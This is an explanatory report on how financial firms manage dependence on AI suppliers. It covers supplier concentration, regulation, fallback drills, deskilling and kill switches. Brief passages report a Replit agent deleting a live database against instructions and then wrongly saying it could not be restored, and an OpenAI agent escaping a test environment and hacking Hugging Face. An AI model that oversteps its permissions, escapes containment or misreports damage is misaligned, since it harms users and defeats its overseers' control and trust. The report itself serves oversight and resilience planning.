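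The government relied on two statutes, and courts have ruled differently on each. A federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that the designation under the first statute was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second statute in a 2–1 ruling. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system might "fail to engage" because of limits trained into the model. The dissenting judge thought Congress had written the law against threats such as foreign sabotage.

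Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) described a rehearing as likely. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, and the California ruling also stands.

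According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), some contractors may have to identify where they use Anthropic products in government work, "directly or indirectly", report that use, and stop if told to. A contractor that has never bought anything from Anthropic could therefore have to look for Claude inside other companies' software, which takes much longer without a record of which models each product uses.

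The Pentagon's complaint was also about dependence, because it objected to a supplier deciding what the model would and wouldn't do. Companies accept such limits whenever they agree to a developer's terms of use, usually without considering them a business risk.

### Quieter changes

Most changes in access do not lead to a court case. A developer retires a model, and the vendor has to move its product to another. The developer raises its prices, and the vendor passes on the increase. New terms may forbid a use that the insurer relies on, or allow the vendor to keep customers' photographs for longer. A competitor might buy the vendor and discontinue the product.

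Replacing a model takes work even when the new one is better, because the insurer's test results apply to the old one. The insurer can reduce that work by keeping the 200 claims from its blind comparison, running each new model on them, and comparing the results. It has to replace some of the claims each year, or the test will favor models that know last year's prices. It also needs access to the new model before the vendor retires the old one, which it probably won't get unless the contract provides for it.

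### Contract terms and exit plans

DORA requires EU financial firms to include certain terms in their technology contracts. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* (2026) lists incident notification, disaster recovery, access to data and its return, termination rights, audit and inspection, cooperation with regulators, and subcontracting. Companies in other sectors can use the same list. AI contracts also need a term requiring notice of model changes, which APRA found was often missing.

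The insurer can calculate how much notice it needs before a vendor withdraws the claims system. With its price list for small claims, it can keep the backlog below 2,000 for 43 working days. If finding, connecting and testing a replacement would take 130 working days, or about six months, then

130 − 43 = 87 working days

The insurer should therefore ask for at least four months' notice. It still needs a fallback, because a vendor that goes bankrupt won't give any notice.

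Audit rights are worth little to a small customer that can't afford to use them. The Financial Stability Board suggests independent auditors or pooled audits, in which several customers share the cost of one inspection. If the vendor refuses both, the insurer can ask for warranties or an indemnity (a promise to cover certain losses), though the money wouldn't clear a backlog.

Portability means the insurer can take what it needs to another supplier in a form that supplier can use. Besides customer records, which people tend to think of first, the insurer would want the instructions it wrote for the system, the past estimates and every correction its handlers made. Without these, it would have to start from scratch with the next system.

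Adding a second supplier is the most obvious way to avoid depending on one, and the most expensive. The insurer would have to pay for a second subscription, connect another system to its records, test it, and trust another company with customers' medical details. It could keep the backup working by sending it 25 of each day's 500 claims. Comparing the two systems' estimates for those claims each day might also reveal a fault in either system.

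The backup is much less useful if it shares a cloud with the main system. Suppose half of all vendors of claims software use one cloud, 30% use a second and 20% a third. If the insurer picks two vendors without asking about this, the chance that they share a cloud is

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

This is again the sum of squared shares, which here gives the chance that two random choices coincide. ITPro reports that after the Google outage, Scott Dawson, who runs the payments company DECTA UK, asked how many banks know whether their backup supplier uses the same Google infrastructure as their main one.

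The insurer could replace its AI vendor with the price list, or with a model with downloadable weights that it runs on its own machines, where no developer could withdraw or alter it. The insurer would have to maintain the model and read its licence, since some developers restrict how companies may use such models. Whichever option it chooses, the insurer needs a switching exercise to show that it works.

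### The case for a few large suppliers

Spreading work across many suppliers can make a company less reliable. A large provider can usually afford more security staff and spare capacity than a start-up, and is less likely to run out of money. A company with three suppliers can also question each one more closely than a company with thirty.

If the insurer buys its claims system, fraud model and medical summaries from three small vendors, and each has four days of outage a year, one system is down on twelve days a year. If a single large provider runs all three and fails for one day a year, the insurer loses all three systems at once, but only on that day. The handlers could not cover everything that day, but the fraud checks and injury reports could wait until the next morning.

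A long outage at the large provider would change the answer. By the sixth day the claims backlog alone would pass 2,000, and no staff would be free to run the other two fallbacks. The October and November outages were far shorter, so they count in favour of concentration for an insurer. They still count against it for a payments company, because its customers are waiting at a till.

Errors that don't interrupt service are a stronger objection to relying on one provider. If one model misjudges the damage to electric cars, every product built on it may do the same, including a second system that the insurer bought to check the first. Sheldon Mills's review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reported by CNA in July 2026, warned that shared models and clouds could create herding and common points of failure across the financial system. A sensible compromise for the insurer is to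 use one large provider for most work but require a different model wherever one AI system checks another.

### Direct supervision of suppliers

A supplier can be a sensible choice for one insurer but a dangerous one if every insurer chooses it. No single customer can fix that, so financial supervisors have begun to oversee some suppliers directly.

The EU's three financial supervisory authorities named the first 19 critical providers under DORA on 18 November 2025. PwC Legal's *ESAs Publish First List Of Critical ICT Third-party Providers Under DORA* (2025) lists them, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Bloomberg and SAP. The authorities can inspect these companies and demand remedies. If a serious problem persists, national authorities can make financial firms suspend or end their use of a service, so a firm could also lose a supplier through oversight.

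None of the 19 is a specialist AI company, although the large cloud providers also sell access to AI models. AI companies will probably be added. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said on 2 December 2026 that they were interested in joining and likely to meet the criteria, but he gave no timetable, according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected an AI firm on the list "sooner rather than later".

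The authorities work largely from the contract registers that firms submit. According to Mondaq's *ESAs Release Guide On DORA Oversight Of Critical Third-party Providers* (2025), they consider how much damage a provider's failure would do, which firms rely on it, how many critical functions ultimately involve it, and how easily firms could replace it. An AI model developer that reaches banks mainly through other companies' software will therefore look less important than it is if the banks haven't traced their reliance on it.

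Britain's critical third parties regime took effect on 1 January 2025, but the Treasury named no provider until July 2026, after members of Parliament complained about the delay. Since 13 July, regulators have overseen Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The regime covers only the systemic services they provide to the financial sector. National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026) notes that the law sets no limit on how many providers the Treasury may add. Parliament's Treasury Committee has said the government may need to add specific AI firms, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

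Google had an outage in October, three months after its designation. That is too soon to judge the regime, but the outage shows that a supervised supplier can still fail. Regulators could at least ask Google for an explanation that its customers might struggle to get. The FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services* makes clear that firms remain responsible for managing their own suppliers.

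South Africa is at an earlier stage. On 1 December 2026, its Financial Sector Conduct Authority, Prudential Authority and central bank published a discussion paper on AI in finance. The regulators want comments on whether firms rely too heavily on a few AI providers (van Rooyen, 2026, *Regulators want answers on use of AI in financial sector*) and how firms should manage the risks of models and suppliers (ITWeb, *Financial sector AI sprints ahead of rules*).

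Head Topics' *SA Regulators Probe AI Vendor Concentration Risks in Finance*, a summary of a TechCentral story, reports that the regulators ask what would happen if many institutions relied on the same model, vendor or data pipeline. They also raise the idea of a category of "systemically important AI service providers", similar to the one for banks. Comments are due by 26 February 2027.

The paper also notes that most AI adopters outside the largest banks depend entirely on vendors for material functions. It suggests that small firms may need tougher governance duties, rather than the lighter ones they usually get, because they can't see how their models work. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because small firms also have the least power to make vendors answer their questions, and tougher duties won't give them more. Direct oversight of vendors would help them more.

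## Testing whether work continues without the AI

Supervisors can question a supplier, but only the company can find out whether its staff could work without the supplier's product. The motor insurer has a fallback plan for its claims system: it would settle small claims from a price list and have eight handlers assess the rest. It has timed some handlers and done the arithmetic, but it has not tried the plan. It could test the plan in four ways, and it makes sense to start with the cheapest, because cheap tests find mistakes that would spoil the expensive ones.

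### From a discussion to a live shutdown

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would respond to a failure talk through an invented one. A facilitator announces that the claims system stopped at nine on Monday, then adds complications, such as a supplier who doesn't answer the phone. The claims manager says the handlers will use the price list, and the head of technology points out that the only copy is inside the claims system. In half a day, a dozen people have found a flaw that would have wrecked the insurer's plan. Tabletop exercises are also good at exposing unclear authority and plans that rely on the same people. They are a poor test of speed, because participants describe the work instead of doing it.

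Companies can borrow scenarios for these tests. The Financial Stability Board describes a scenario library that British authorities and financial firms share. The library's 2026 edition added scenarios about AI, including one in which a criminal uses AI agents to get past a firm's controls, create staff accounts and use those accounts to commit fraud. The board also suggests that firms explore joint tests with their AI suppliers.

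The next step up is a parallel run, in which handlers assess some real claims by hand while the AI system carries on as usual. The insurer still pays the amount set by the usual process, so customers are unaffected. This test is harder than the blind comparison, which hides only the recommendation, because handlers have to do without everything the system supplies, including the details it copies from garage estimates. A parallel run measures accuracy and working time, and the insurer got its figure of 20 minutes a claim by timing handlers in much this way. That figure is probably too low, because managers tend to pick good handlers for such a test, nobody is waiting on the phone, and the handlers don't have to get a payment to the bank.

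The third test is a switch to another model. The insurer can first run the new model on the 200 claims it kept from its blind comparison, then send it live work. This shows whether the connections work and whether instructions written for the old model still produce sensible estimates. The test should include a full day's volume, since a backup that normally handles 25 claims a day may not cope with 500. Even a successful switch doesn't test whether people could do the work, or whether the backup would have enough capacity if the main supplier's other customers all switched to it at once.

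The most demanding test is a planned shutdown of the AI during live service. A cautious company begins with one team for an hour and works up to a whole day. It decides beforehand what would end the test early, and keeps the AI ready to restart. Only this test shows how the whole operation behaves, including telephones, payments and the restart. But staff know the date and know the system will be back the next morning, so a real outage is likely to go worse.

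### What the insurer's exercise found

The insurer switches off its claims system for one ordinary Wednesday. It leaves the price list aside because it wants to time every kind of claim. The eight handlers have 52 productive hours between them and expect to clear 156 claims, but they clear 78.

52 hours ÷ 78 claims = 40 minutes a claim

500 claims × 40 minutes = 333 hours a day

333 ÷ 6.5 = 51.3, so full manual work needs 52 people, not 26

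Much of the extra time went on work that nobody had counted because the system normally did it, such as phoning garages for missing details, looking up part prices and typing payments into the bank's form. The recruits also kept interrupting the experienced handlers with questions. Larger claims took an hour instead of 30 minutes, which is a problem for the price-list plan too.

| | Estimate before the exercise | After the exercise |
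|---|---|---|
| People needed to do everything by hand | 26 | 52 |
| Day the backlog passes 2,000, all by hand | 6th | 5th |
| Day the backlog passes 2,000, with the price list | 44th | 21st |
| Handlers needed to keep up, with the price list | 12 | 24 |

The insurer had also used the old figures to work out how much notice its vendor should give before withdrawing the system. It now needs 110 working days instead of 87, or about five months instead of four.

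One Wednesday is a small sample, and people usually get faster with practice. The insurer could have two handlers work by hand for a fortnight while the other six continue using the AI. If the average time per claim fell to 30 minutes, full manual work would need 39 people. During the shutdown, people also decided 78 claims without the AI. If the payments on those claims were noticeably higher or lower than usual for similar claims, the insurer should find out which amounts were right.

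### Whether people lose the skill

The exercise doesn't show how much of the delay came from missing information and how much from handlers who had forgotten how to assess a claim. The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was used, so doctors still did many examinations unaided. The study compares unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of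 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%, which was higher than the 22.4% with it off but no better than the 28.4% the doctors had achieved before they had any AI. A company that first measures its staff's performance after introducing AI could credit the AI with repairing a loss that it may have caused.

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, though the result held when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. Workload is harder to rule out. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the study has no data on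 how long they spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, also thinks differences between the two groups of patients probably remain. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed, and measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among experienced doctors the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the AI and 27.2% afterwards. Among inexperienced doctors it was 31.9% before, 39.5% with the AI and 36.3% afterwards, but the last figure was no real gain over the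 first after adjusting for differences between patients.

The two results are compatible. The Polish doctors worked unaided on some days while using AI on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. That would not help much in an outage, when the company needs the skill immediately. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a modest loss, because it had few doctors and some of the inexperienced ones did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

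Other research also suggests that AI does not cause a general loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, although the doctors may have improved with experience over that time. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but it included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one.

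The insurer is in a worse position than the colonoscopy doctors, who still carried out every examination themselves. Its handlers no longer estimate small claims, and its recruits never learned how. If each handler assessed one claim a day by hand, the team would spend 5.3 hours a day on this practice, about a tenth of its productive time. Comparing recruits with experienced handlers over several months would show whether the recruits were learning and the others were keeping their skill.

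### Stopping a system that is going wrong

Someone chose when to switch the system off in the exercise, but in a real fault it may still be running, and someone has to stop it, possibly without knowing what is wrong.

Improvising a shutdown can be expensive, as Knight Capital, an American securities trading firm, found on 1 August 2012. Its software followed written rules and was not AI, but the difficulty was the same. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, staff had installed new code on seven of eight servers and missed the eighth, where an old function started running again and sent out a flood of unwanted orders. Staff tried to fix this by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which spread the fault to them. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

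A company therefore has to decide in advance who may stop a system, and that person or a deputy must be on duty whenever it runs. The motor insurer's AI settles 350 small claims a day, about 44 an hour. If it takes two hours to find a manager with the authority to stop it, about 88 more payments go out. Someone else should have the authority to restart it, so that they can ask what has changed since the fault.

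People hesitate to stop a system if they can only shut it down completely. The Financial Stability Board's June draft uses "kill switch" for a range of measures, from complete shutdown to a gradual handover to people. If the insurer suspects only the estimates for electric cars, it can send those 20 claims a day to two handlers. A claims manager will do that on a suspicion, but will want proof before shutting down the whole system and adding 422 claims a day to the backlog.

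The vendor hosts the insurer's claims system, so the insurer can't switch it off. It can only stop sending claims and stop acting on the results. CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, says that shutdown requires written procedures for returning to an earlier version and a way to divert work from the model; both must be in place before a fault occurs.

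### Permissions, half-finished work and linked agents

An AI agent is harder to stop than a system that only produces estimates. Telling it to stop is not enough, as the software investor Jason Lemkin found in July 2025 while building an application with an agent from Replit, a coding company. By Lemkin's account, the agent deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing, and then reported that the data could not be restored. Lemkin believed it at first, but Replit's rollback function did restore the data. A company needs to know from its own tests which backups work, because it can't rely on the agent that caused the damage to know how to repair it.

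The reliable way to stop an agent is to withdraw its access in the systems it acts on. For the insurer's filing agent, that means cancelling its account in the document store. This works only if the agent has its own account. If the agent uses a clerk's login, cancelling that login also locks out the clerk. If the agent has a second login that nobody recorded, it keeps working. APRA found that the firms it examined had not yet adapted their access controls to AI agents. The Financial Stability Board recommends giving agents the minimum access they need, which also leaves less access to cancel in an emergency.

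Work in progress needs its own procedure. When an agent stops, some payments have gone out, some haven't started, and a few may be in doubt because the agent hadn't recorded them yet. If someone restarts the agent too soon, it may pay those customers twice. The insurer can prevent this by giving every payment a unique reference and having the payment system refuse repeats. A person should also check for customers who have received a letter promising money but haven't received the money.

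When agents are linked, a single off switch is unreliable. Suppose the agent that proposes compensation in the complaints chain starts suggesting too much, so the claims manager switches it off. The agent that makes the payments still has 30 of those proposals waiting and pays them all. Switching off the model behind the whole chain would stop the payments, but also the medical summaries and anything else that runs on it, just when the handlers need help. According to PYMNTS, the board warns in its final text that highly autonomous agents may cause "disruption to connected systems".

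It is better to block the payments first, because they do the harm, then stop the agents, starting with the last and working back to the first, and then sort out the unfinished cases. The insurer can rehearse this on a test copy with invented customers, and should measure the time from the alarm to the last payment. Returning to last month's model corrects future claims, but to correct past underpayments, the insurer has to find the affected customers by searching its decision log for the faulty version.

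### How ready banks say they are

In April, Wolters Kluwer surveyed 230 US banking professionals for its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) and asked which part of responding to AI incidents their institution was least prepared for. About 34% chose protocols for shutting a model down and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. The rest chose compensating customers or dealing with attacks on the AI.

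The question shows which area respondents consider weakest, but not how weak it is. Someone at a bank with an excellent shutdown procedure might still name it as the weakest area, and someone at a bank with none might name reporting. In its press release, Wolters Kluwer (2026) nevertheless describes the 34% as saying that such protocols "aren't in place". American Banker's headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, goes further by adding the two largest groups together. The respondents were individuals, so several may work at the same bank. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products, doesn't explain how it chose them.

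Grant Thornton (2026), a consultancy, asked a more useful question in its survey of 950 executives, and banks were more likely than any other industry to say that their AI controls were untested. This may partly be because bankers are more aware of what testing involves. A company learns more about its own readiness from one timed drill than from either survey.

### What a fallback is worth paying for

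The insurer would need 44 more people to process all its claims by hand. At £40,000 each, they would cost £1.76 million a year, which would cancel much of the saving from using AI. They would also lose their skill unless they regularly did some of the work. The exercise lets the insurer compare this option with cheaper ones.

| Fallback | Extra cost a year | How long it keeps the backlog within 2,000 |
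|---|---|---|
| 52 people do everything by hand | £1.76 million | Indefinitely |
| Price list, with 24 handlers | £640,000 | Indefinitely |
| Price list, with the present eight handlers | Upkeep of the list | 20 working days |
| Urgent claims only, and the rest wait | None | Four working days |

The last option is better than it looks. If the eight handlers took claims in the order they arrived, the backlog would pass 2,000 on the fifth day, the same day as if they did no work. They would help customers more by starting with those who can't drive their cars. If there are 40 such claims a day and each takes an hour, the handlers can deal with them all and have 12 hours left over each day. Customers with minor damage, such as a dented door, would wait, and the insurer should tell them so.

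Apart from its upkeep, the price list costs money only when the insurer uses it. If the insurer overpaid by an average of £40 on 350 small claims during a one-day outage, the outage would cost it £14,000. Simple methods sometimes do better than people expect. The Financial Stability Board describes a large bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business, found that it did not consistently beat the existing non-AI model, and kept the existing one. The insurer should run its list over the stored claims every year and update the prices, so that they are not years out of date when an outage happens.

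Sixteen extra handlers would matter only in an outage longer than 20 working days, most likely because the vendor had failed. If that happened once in 20 years, the insurer would have spent £12.8 million on the extra handlers to prepare for it. It would be cheaper to arrange for an outside firm to supply 16 assessors within 20 days. For the remaining 110 working days needed to replace the system, they would cost about £300,000 at ordinary wages and probably more at temporary rates. Other insurers may use the same vendor and call the same firm, so the contract should reserve a set number of assessors.

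A second AI system could take over faster than any of these, and may be worth its subscription if a separate test shows that it can handle a full day's claims. The insurer should still keep the price list in case both systems fail at once. For the filing agent and the writing assistant, the insurer can accept the interruption and record how long it is willing to wait.

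## Answering the board and the regulator

The motor insurer now has measured figures for most of what its directors and regulator are likely to ask about its claims system. It can use the same records to answer both, but they ask for different reasons, so an answer that satisfies one may not satisfy the other.

### What supervisors ask

IOSCO's May 2026 toolkit for supervisors of capital markets probably has the widest reach of any list of questions, because the organisation's 130 members regulate 99% of those markets. According to Regulation Tomorrow, its questions cover four areas: governance and risk management, outside suppliers, disclosure to clients and regulators, and record-keeping and reporting. IOSCO also published it as a separate extract for on-site examinations, as Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026) notes.

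Kris Nathanail, IOSCO's director for standards development, said on a podcast for British investment managers that supervisors would put the toolkit's questions to a firm and check its answers against evidence of what is happening there (IA talks AI, *IOSCO launch AI supervisory toolkit*, 2026). At the insurer, a supervisor could read the procedure, in which a handler approves every payment, and then ask for the log of opened files. XBRL International's *IOSCO publishes supervisory toolkit for AI regulation* (2026) adds that the toolkit calls for AI inventories, logs of AI-generated outcomes, and continuity plans that explicitly cover AI failures.

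American bank regulators have published no such list, but Reuters has reported many of their questions. In June, examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, identity checks on new customers and sanctions screening, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. They also asked about suppliers, subcontractors, client data and contingency plans. By October the questions had turned to AI agents. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation were asking:

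- what limits a bank sets on its agents;
- how it monitors and approves what they do;
- whether it can track and audit their decisions;
- what stops an agent from exceeding its authority;
- whether people remain involved in key decisions;
- how the bank can shut an autonomous system down.

Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the regulators declined to comment or did not respond. The reports are therefore good evidence of the topics of the regulators' questions, but not of their exact wording or of which answers would satisfy an examiner. The regulators may not have decided which answers are satisfactory, since the sources describe them as still gathering information. Large, mid-size and smaller banks have all received the questions, so a small bank may receive them too.

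### What directors ask

Directors need slightly different questions because they have to decide what the company should do. Control Risks, a consultancy, recommends that boards ask which uses of AI the business can no longer easily do without, who is in charge of each one, how much it may do on its own, and what the plan is if it fails. A company can also apply the firm's short test without a consultant, by checking whether it can see the AI, stop it, reverse what it has done, and substitute something else.

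A supervisor cares about people outside the company. IOSCO's main concerns are investors, fair markets and financial stability, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. A large institution may face close questions about an AI use that its own board rates as low-risk, because a fault there could affect the whole market. A supervisor also sees many firms, and can worry that they all rely on the same supplier even if each chose it sensibly. American regulators have asked banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology, a choice a board might have seen only as a way to save money.

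Directors have to weigh what protection costs. Keeping 24 handlers instead of eight would cost £640,000 a year and let the insurer get through an outage of any length. A supervisor would probably welcome that, while the directors might reasonably prefer a contract for temporary assessors. The directors need a page that sets out the choice, but the supervisor may want the records behind it.

### Can the company see it?

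A supervisor who asks where AI decides is checking whether the company's account of human involvement is true. A director who asks wants to know how much authority has moved into software. The insurer can answer both from its decision map, as long as the map shows what people do as well as what the procedure requires. The AI settles 7,000 of the 10,000 monthly claims alone. For the other 3,000, the best evidence is the blind comparison, which suggests that seeing the AI's figure changes about 330 decisions a month. It would be technically true to say that a person approves every payment, because handlers tick them off in a list, but it would be a weak answer.

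*Who is accountable?* The answer should be a person's name, with proof that this person can change how the system works. Good proof would be the date the claims manager last narrowed the system's use, and the reason. "The AI committee" is a weak answer because no member has to answer alone, and "the vendor" is wrong. Nathanail compared a firm that uses AI to an asset manager that hires an outside valuer but remains responsible for the valuations. When the podcast's host suggested sharing accountability with model developers by contract, Nathanail replied that this would not satisfy supervisors, because the firm still decides what data the model can reach and how to use it.

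Regulators don't all give the same weight to human review. Nathanail said supervisors would always expect a person somewhere in the chain. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board consider retaining overall accountability more important. The insurer's small claims support the second view, since the handlers' approval added almost nothing. An accountable claims manager could have replaced that approval with random checks that work.

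*How would anyone notice an error?* IOSCO suggests that supervisors consider whether a person would detect a problem and could fix it before it caused harm. The insurer should answer with a number of days and a number of customers. It has calculated that its daily checks, if they always include two electric cars, would reveal an underpayment on such cars after about 60 customers. A test with a planted error would give stronger evidence. Someone could secretly lower the system's estimates for electric cars in the checkers' copies, without changing the real payments, and count the days until a checker reports a pattern.

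An overall accuracy figure is a weak answer because a fault in 4% of claims hardly changes it. A report that every performance target has been met is also weak. Control Risks describes advising a software company on a trial of AI in customer service. The trial resolved cases faster, but rewarding the model for speed could lead it to avoid passing difficult cases to staff. The company measured technical and product performance separately from such side effects, and its chief technology officer eventually paused the trial. Control Risks doesn't name the client, so outsiders can't check the account, but the insurer could make the same mistake by judging its claims system mainly on how fast the queue clears.

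### Can the company stop it and reverse it?

*What may an agent do without approval?* Regulators have a practical reason to ask. In July an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as CNA reports. Regulators want to know whether a technical barrier enforces an agent's limits or whether the limits exist only in its instructions. The best evidence for the insurer's filing agent is its list of permissions, exported from the document store, and a test in which the agent tries to delete a folder and is blocked. "We have told it not to delete anything" is a weak answer, as the deletion of a live database at Replit showed.

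The permissions also need to cover what the agent can read. According to CNA, American regulators are asking whether AI tools can access or infer data beyond their authorised limits. The filing agent opens medical letters to work out whose they are, so the insurer should be able to explain what else the agent could do with the contents.

*Who can stop the system, and how quickly?* The asker wants to know whether anyone has tried. The insurer would show the result of a drill, including the time from the alarm to the last automatic payment. It would also show a rota naming the person on duty, because a kill switch is a weak answer if the only person who knows how to use it works part-time. It should also explain how it would restart the system. One of Reuters' sources said euro zone supervisors want banks to be able to switch systems off and on again in a controlled manner.

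*Could the company put its errors right?* IOSCO's risk factors include how many clients an incident could affect and whether they would have effective means of redress. The insurer can prepare its answer by choosing an earlier version of the claims model and timing how long it takes to list every customer whose claim that version assessed. If the decision log didn't record the version, the insurer will find out during this exercise rather than after a real fault. "Customers can appeal" is a weak answer because underpaid customers rarely know they have anything to appeal.

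For some errors, having a backup matters more than apologizing. British supervisors are encouraging the largest banks to examine "bare metal" recovery, which means systems entirely independent of the bank's main technology, Reuters' sources said. These systems are expensive to build and maintain. The insurer can get some of the same protection cheaply by keeping copies of its customer folders and price list where neither the filing agent nor the claims system can reach them.

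### Can the company substitute it?

*Which critical operations would stop without AI?* A plan for manual work is an answer only if someone has tested it. The insurer's handlers expected to clear 156 claims during the shutdown but cleared 78. "Staff would revert to manual processing" is a weak answer without the number of staff, the number of claims they can handle, and how long they can keep doing it.

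The podcast's host asked Nathanail what would happen if the people who remembered the old way of working had left. Nathanail answered that good records of decisions and continuous monitoring would still let a firm understand what had happened. That helps a supervisor reconstruct a decision, but it would not help the insurer much in an outage, because a new recruit with a perfect record of the old procedure would still need an hour or more for a large claim. The company therefore has to show that people practise the old procedure.

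*Which supplier matters most?* A list of vendors by annual spending is usually a weak answer, though directors may expect the name of the vendor with the largest contract. The insurer has nine vendors behind its twelve critical AI uses, but eight of those uses run on one foundation model, which it may never have bought directly. Regulators who ask about subcontractors are checking whether a company has looked that far. The answer should include how long a replacement would take, which for the claims system is about 130 working days. Nathanail said a firm should be able to show how it chose each important vendor, that it understood what it was buying, and how it monitors the result.

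### What does the company not know?

Board members and regulators who ask whether the inventory is complete want to learn whether the company looks for its own gaps. "Our inventory is complete" is a weak answer from any company with more than a handful of staff. "We can't be sure" is not much better on its own, because it gives them nothing to act on.

A good answer states how many AI uses the company may have missed, how it estimated that number, and when it will know more. The insurer has listed 150 AI uses, but the overlap between its staff survey and its logs suggests at least 180, and there could be as many as 300. The answer should also say which kinds are probably missing, such as private chatbots on personal phones. If the supplier refused to answer a question, the insurer can show the question and the refusal.

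### A one-page report for the insurer's board

The report below uses the insurer's test results. It assumes that the directors have adopted a limit of 2,000 waiting claims and a limit of 200 wrong payments from any single fault.

> **Dependence on AI: quarterly report to the board**
>
> The company relies on one AI system to pay its customers. The system settles 7,000 of the 10,000 monthly claims without meaningful review. If it stopped, the price list and the eight handlers would keep the backlog within the limit for 20 working days. Replacing the system would take about 130 working days.

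| Measure | Latest figure | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims settled by AI alone | 7,000 a month, all small | 7,500 a month, or any new type of claim | The board decides before the change goes ahead |
| Reviewed claims in which handlers keep the AI's figure | 99%, against 88% when they can't see it | A gap of 10 points | Threshold passed: an engineer will inspect 50 cars to find out whose figures are right |
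| Time the fallback lasts | 20 working days | 20 working days, the time outside assessors would need to arrive | Threshold reached: the chief operating officer will seek a contract for arrival within 15 |
| Customers underpaid before checks reveal a fault in electric car estimates | About 60, calculated but not tested | 200 | Handlers take over all claims for electric cars |
| Time to stop automatic payments | Not measured | 30 minutes, or about 22 payments | The claims manager will run a drill before the next report |
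| Critical AI uses on the same foundation model | 8 of 12 | 8 | Any further critical use of that model needs the board's approval |

> The company has listed 150 uses of AI, but at least 30 more probably exist, and there could be 150 more. The head of risk will spend a day with each of three teams before the next report to narrow this range. The outage figures come from a single day's exercise. The 88% comes from 200 claims, so the true gap between the two rates could be from 6.5 to 15.5 points. We ask the board to approve the contract for outside assessors, and to decide whether small claims may continue without review, with random daily checks, or whether the company should hire handlers to review them. The claims manager and the head of technology prepared this report, the head of risk checked it, and the chief operating officer signed it.

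Writing the third row reveals a weakness in the fallback plan. The insurer had planned for an outside firm to supply 16 assessors within 20 working days, which is exactly as long as the price list lasts. If one handler resigned, the backlog would pass 2,000 on the 20th day, before the assessors could start. If they could arrive within 15 days, there would be some room.

The directors could dispute any of these thresholds. The ten-point threshold is a judgement, and because the sample is small, the true gap may be below ten points. Acting anyway is sensible because inspecting 50 cars costs little, but the insurer would want a larger sample before redesigning the whole review.

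The report omits the writing assistant, although more people use it than any other AI tool. It also omits the money the claims system saves. Directors should see that figure in the ordinary business report, where it won't distract them from the thresholds.

### Who prepares, checks and signs

The people accountable for each system should prepare the answers because they know what has changed. Somebody else has to check the answers because those people also have the most to lose from a bad figure. Reading the draft is not enough to show whether the figures are right, so the insurer's head of risk chooses two and traces each to its source. For the 7,000 small claims, that means opening the log and counting them.

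An executive who can fund the remedies should sign the page. The head of technology would be a poor choice, because the claims system could meet every technical target while the handlers forget how to assess a claim. In a company of 30 people, the manager who uses the AI might prepare the page, a colleague from another team check it, and the owner sign it. The directors need some preparation too. Nathanail said that board members and senior managers must have the skills to understand what staff present to them, because they can't delegate the responsibility.

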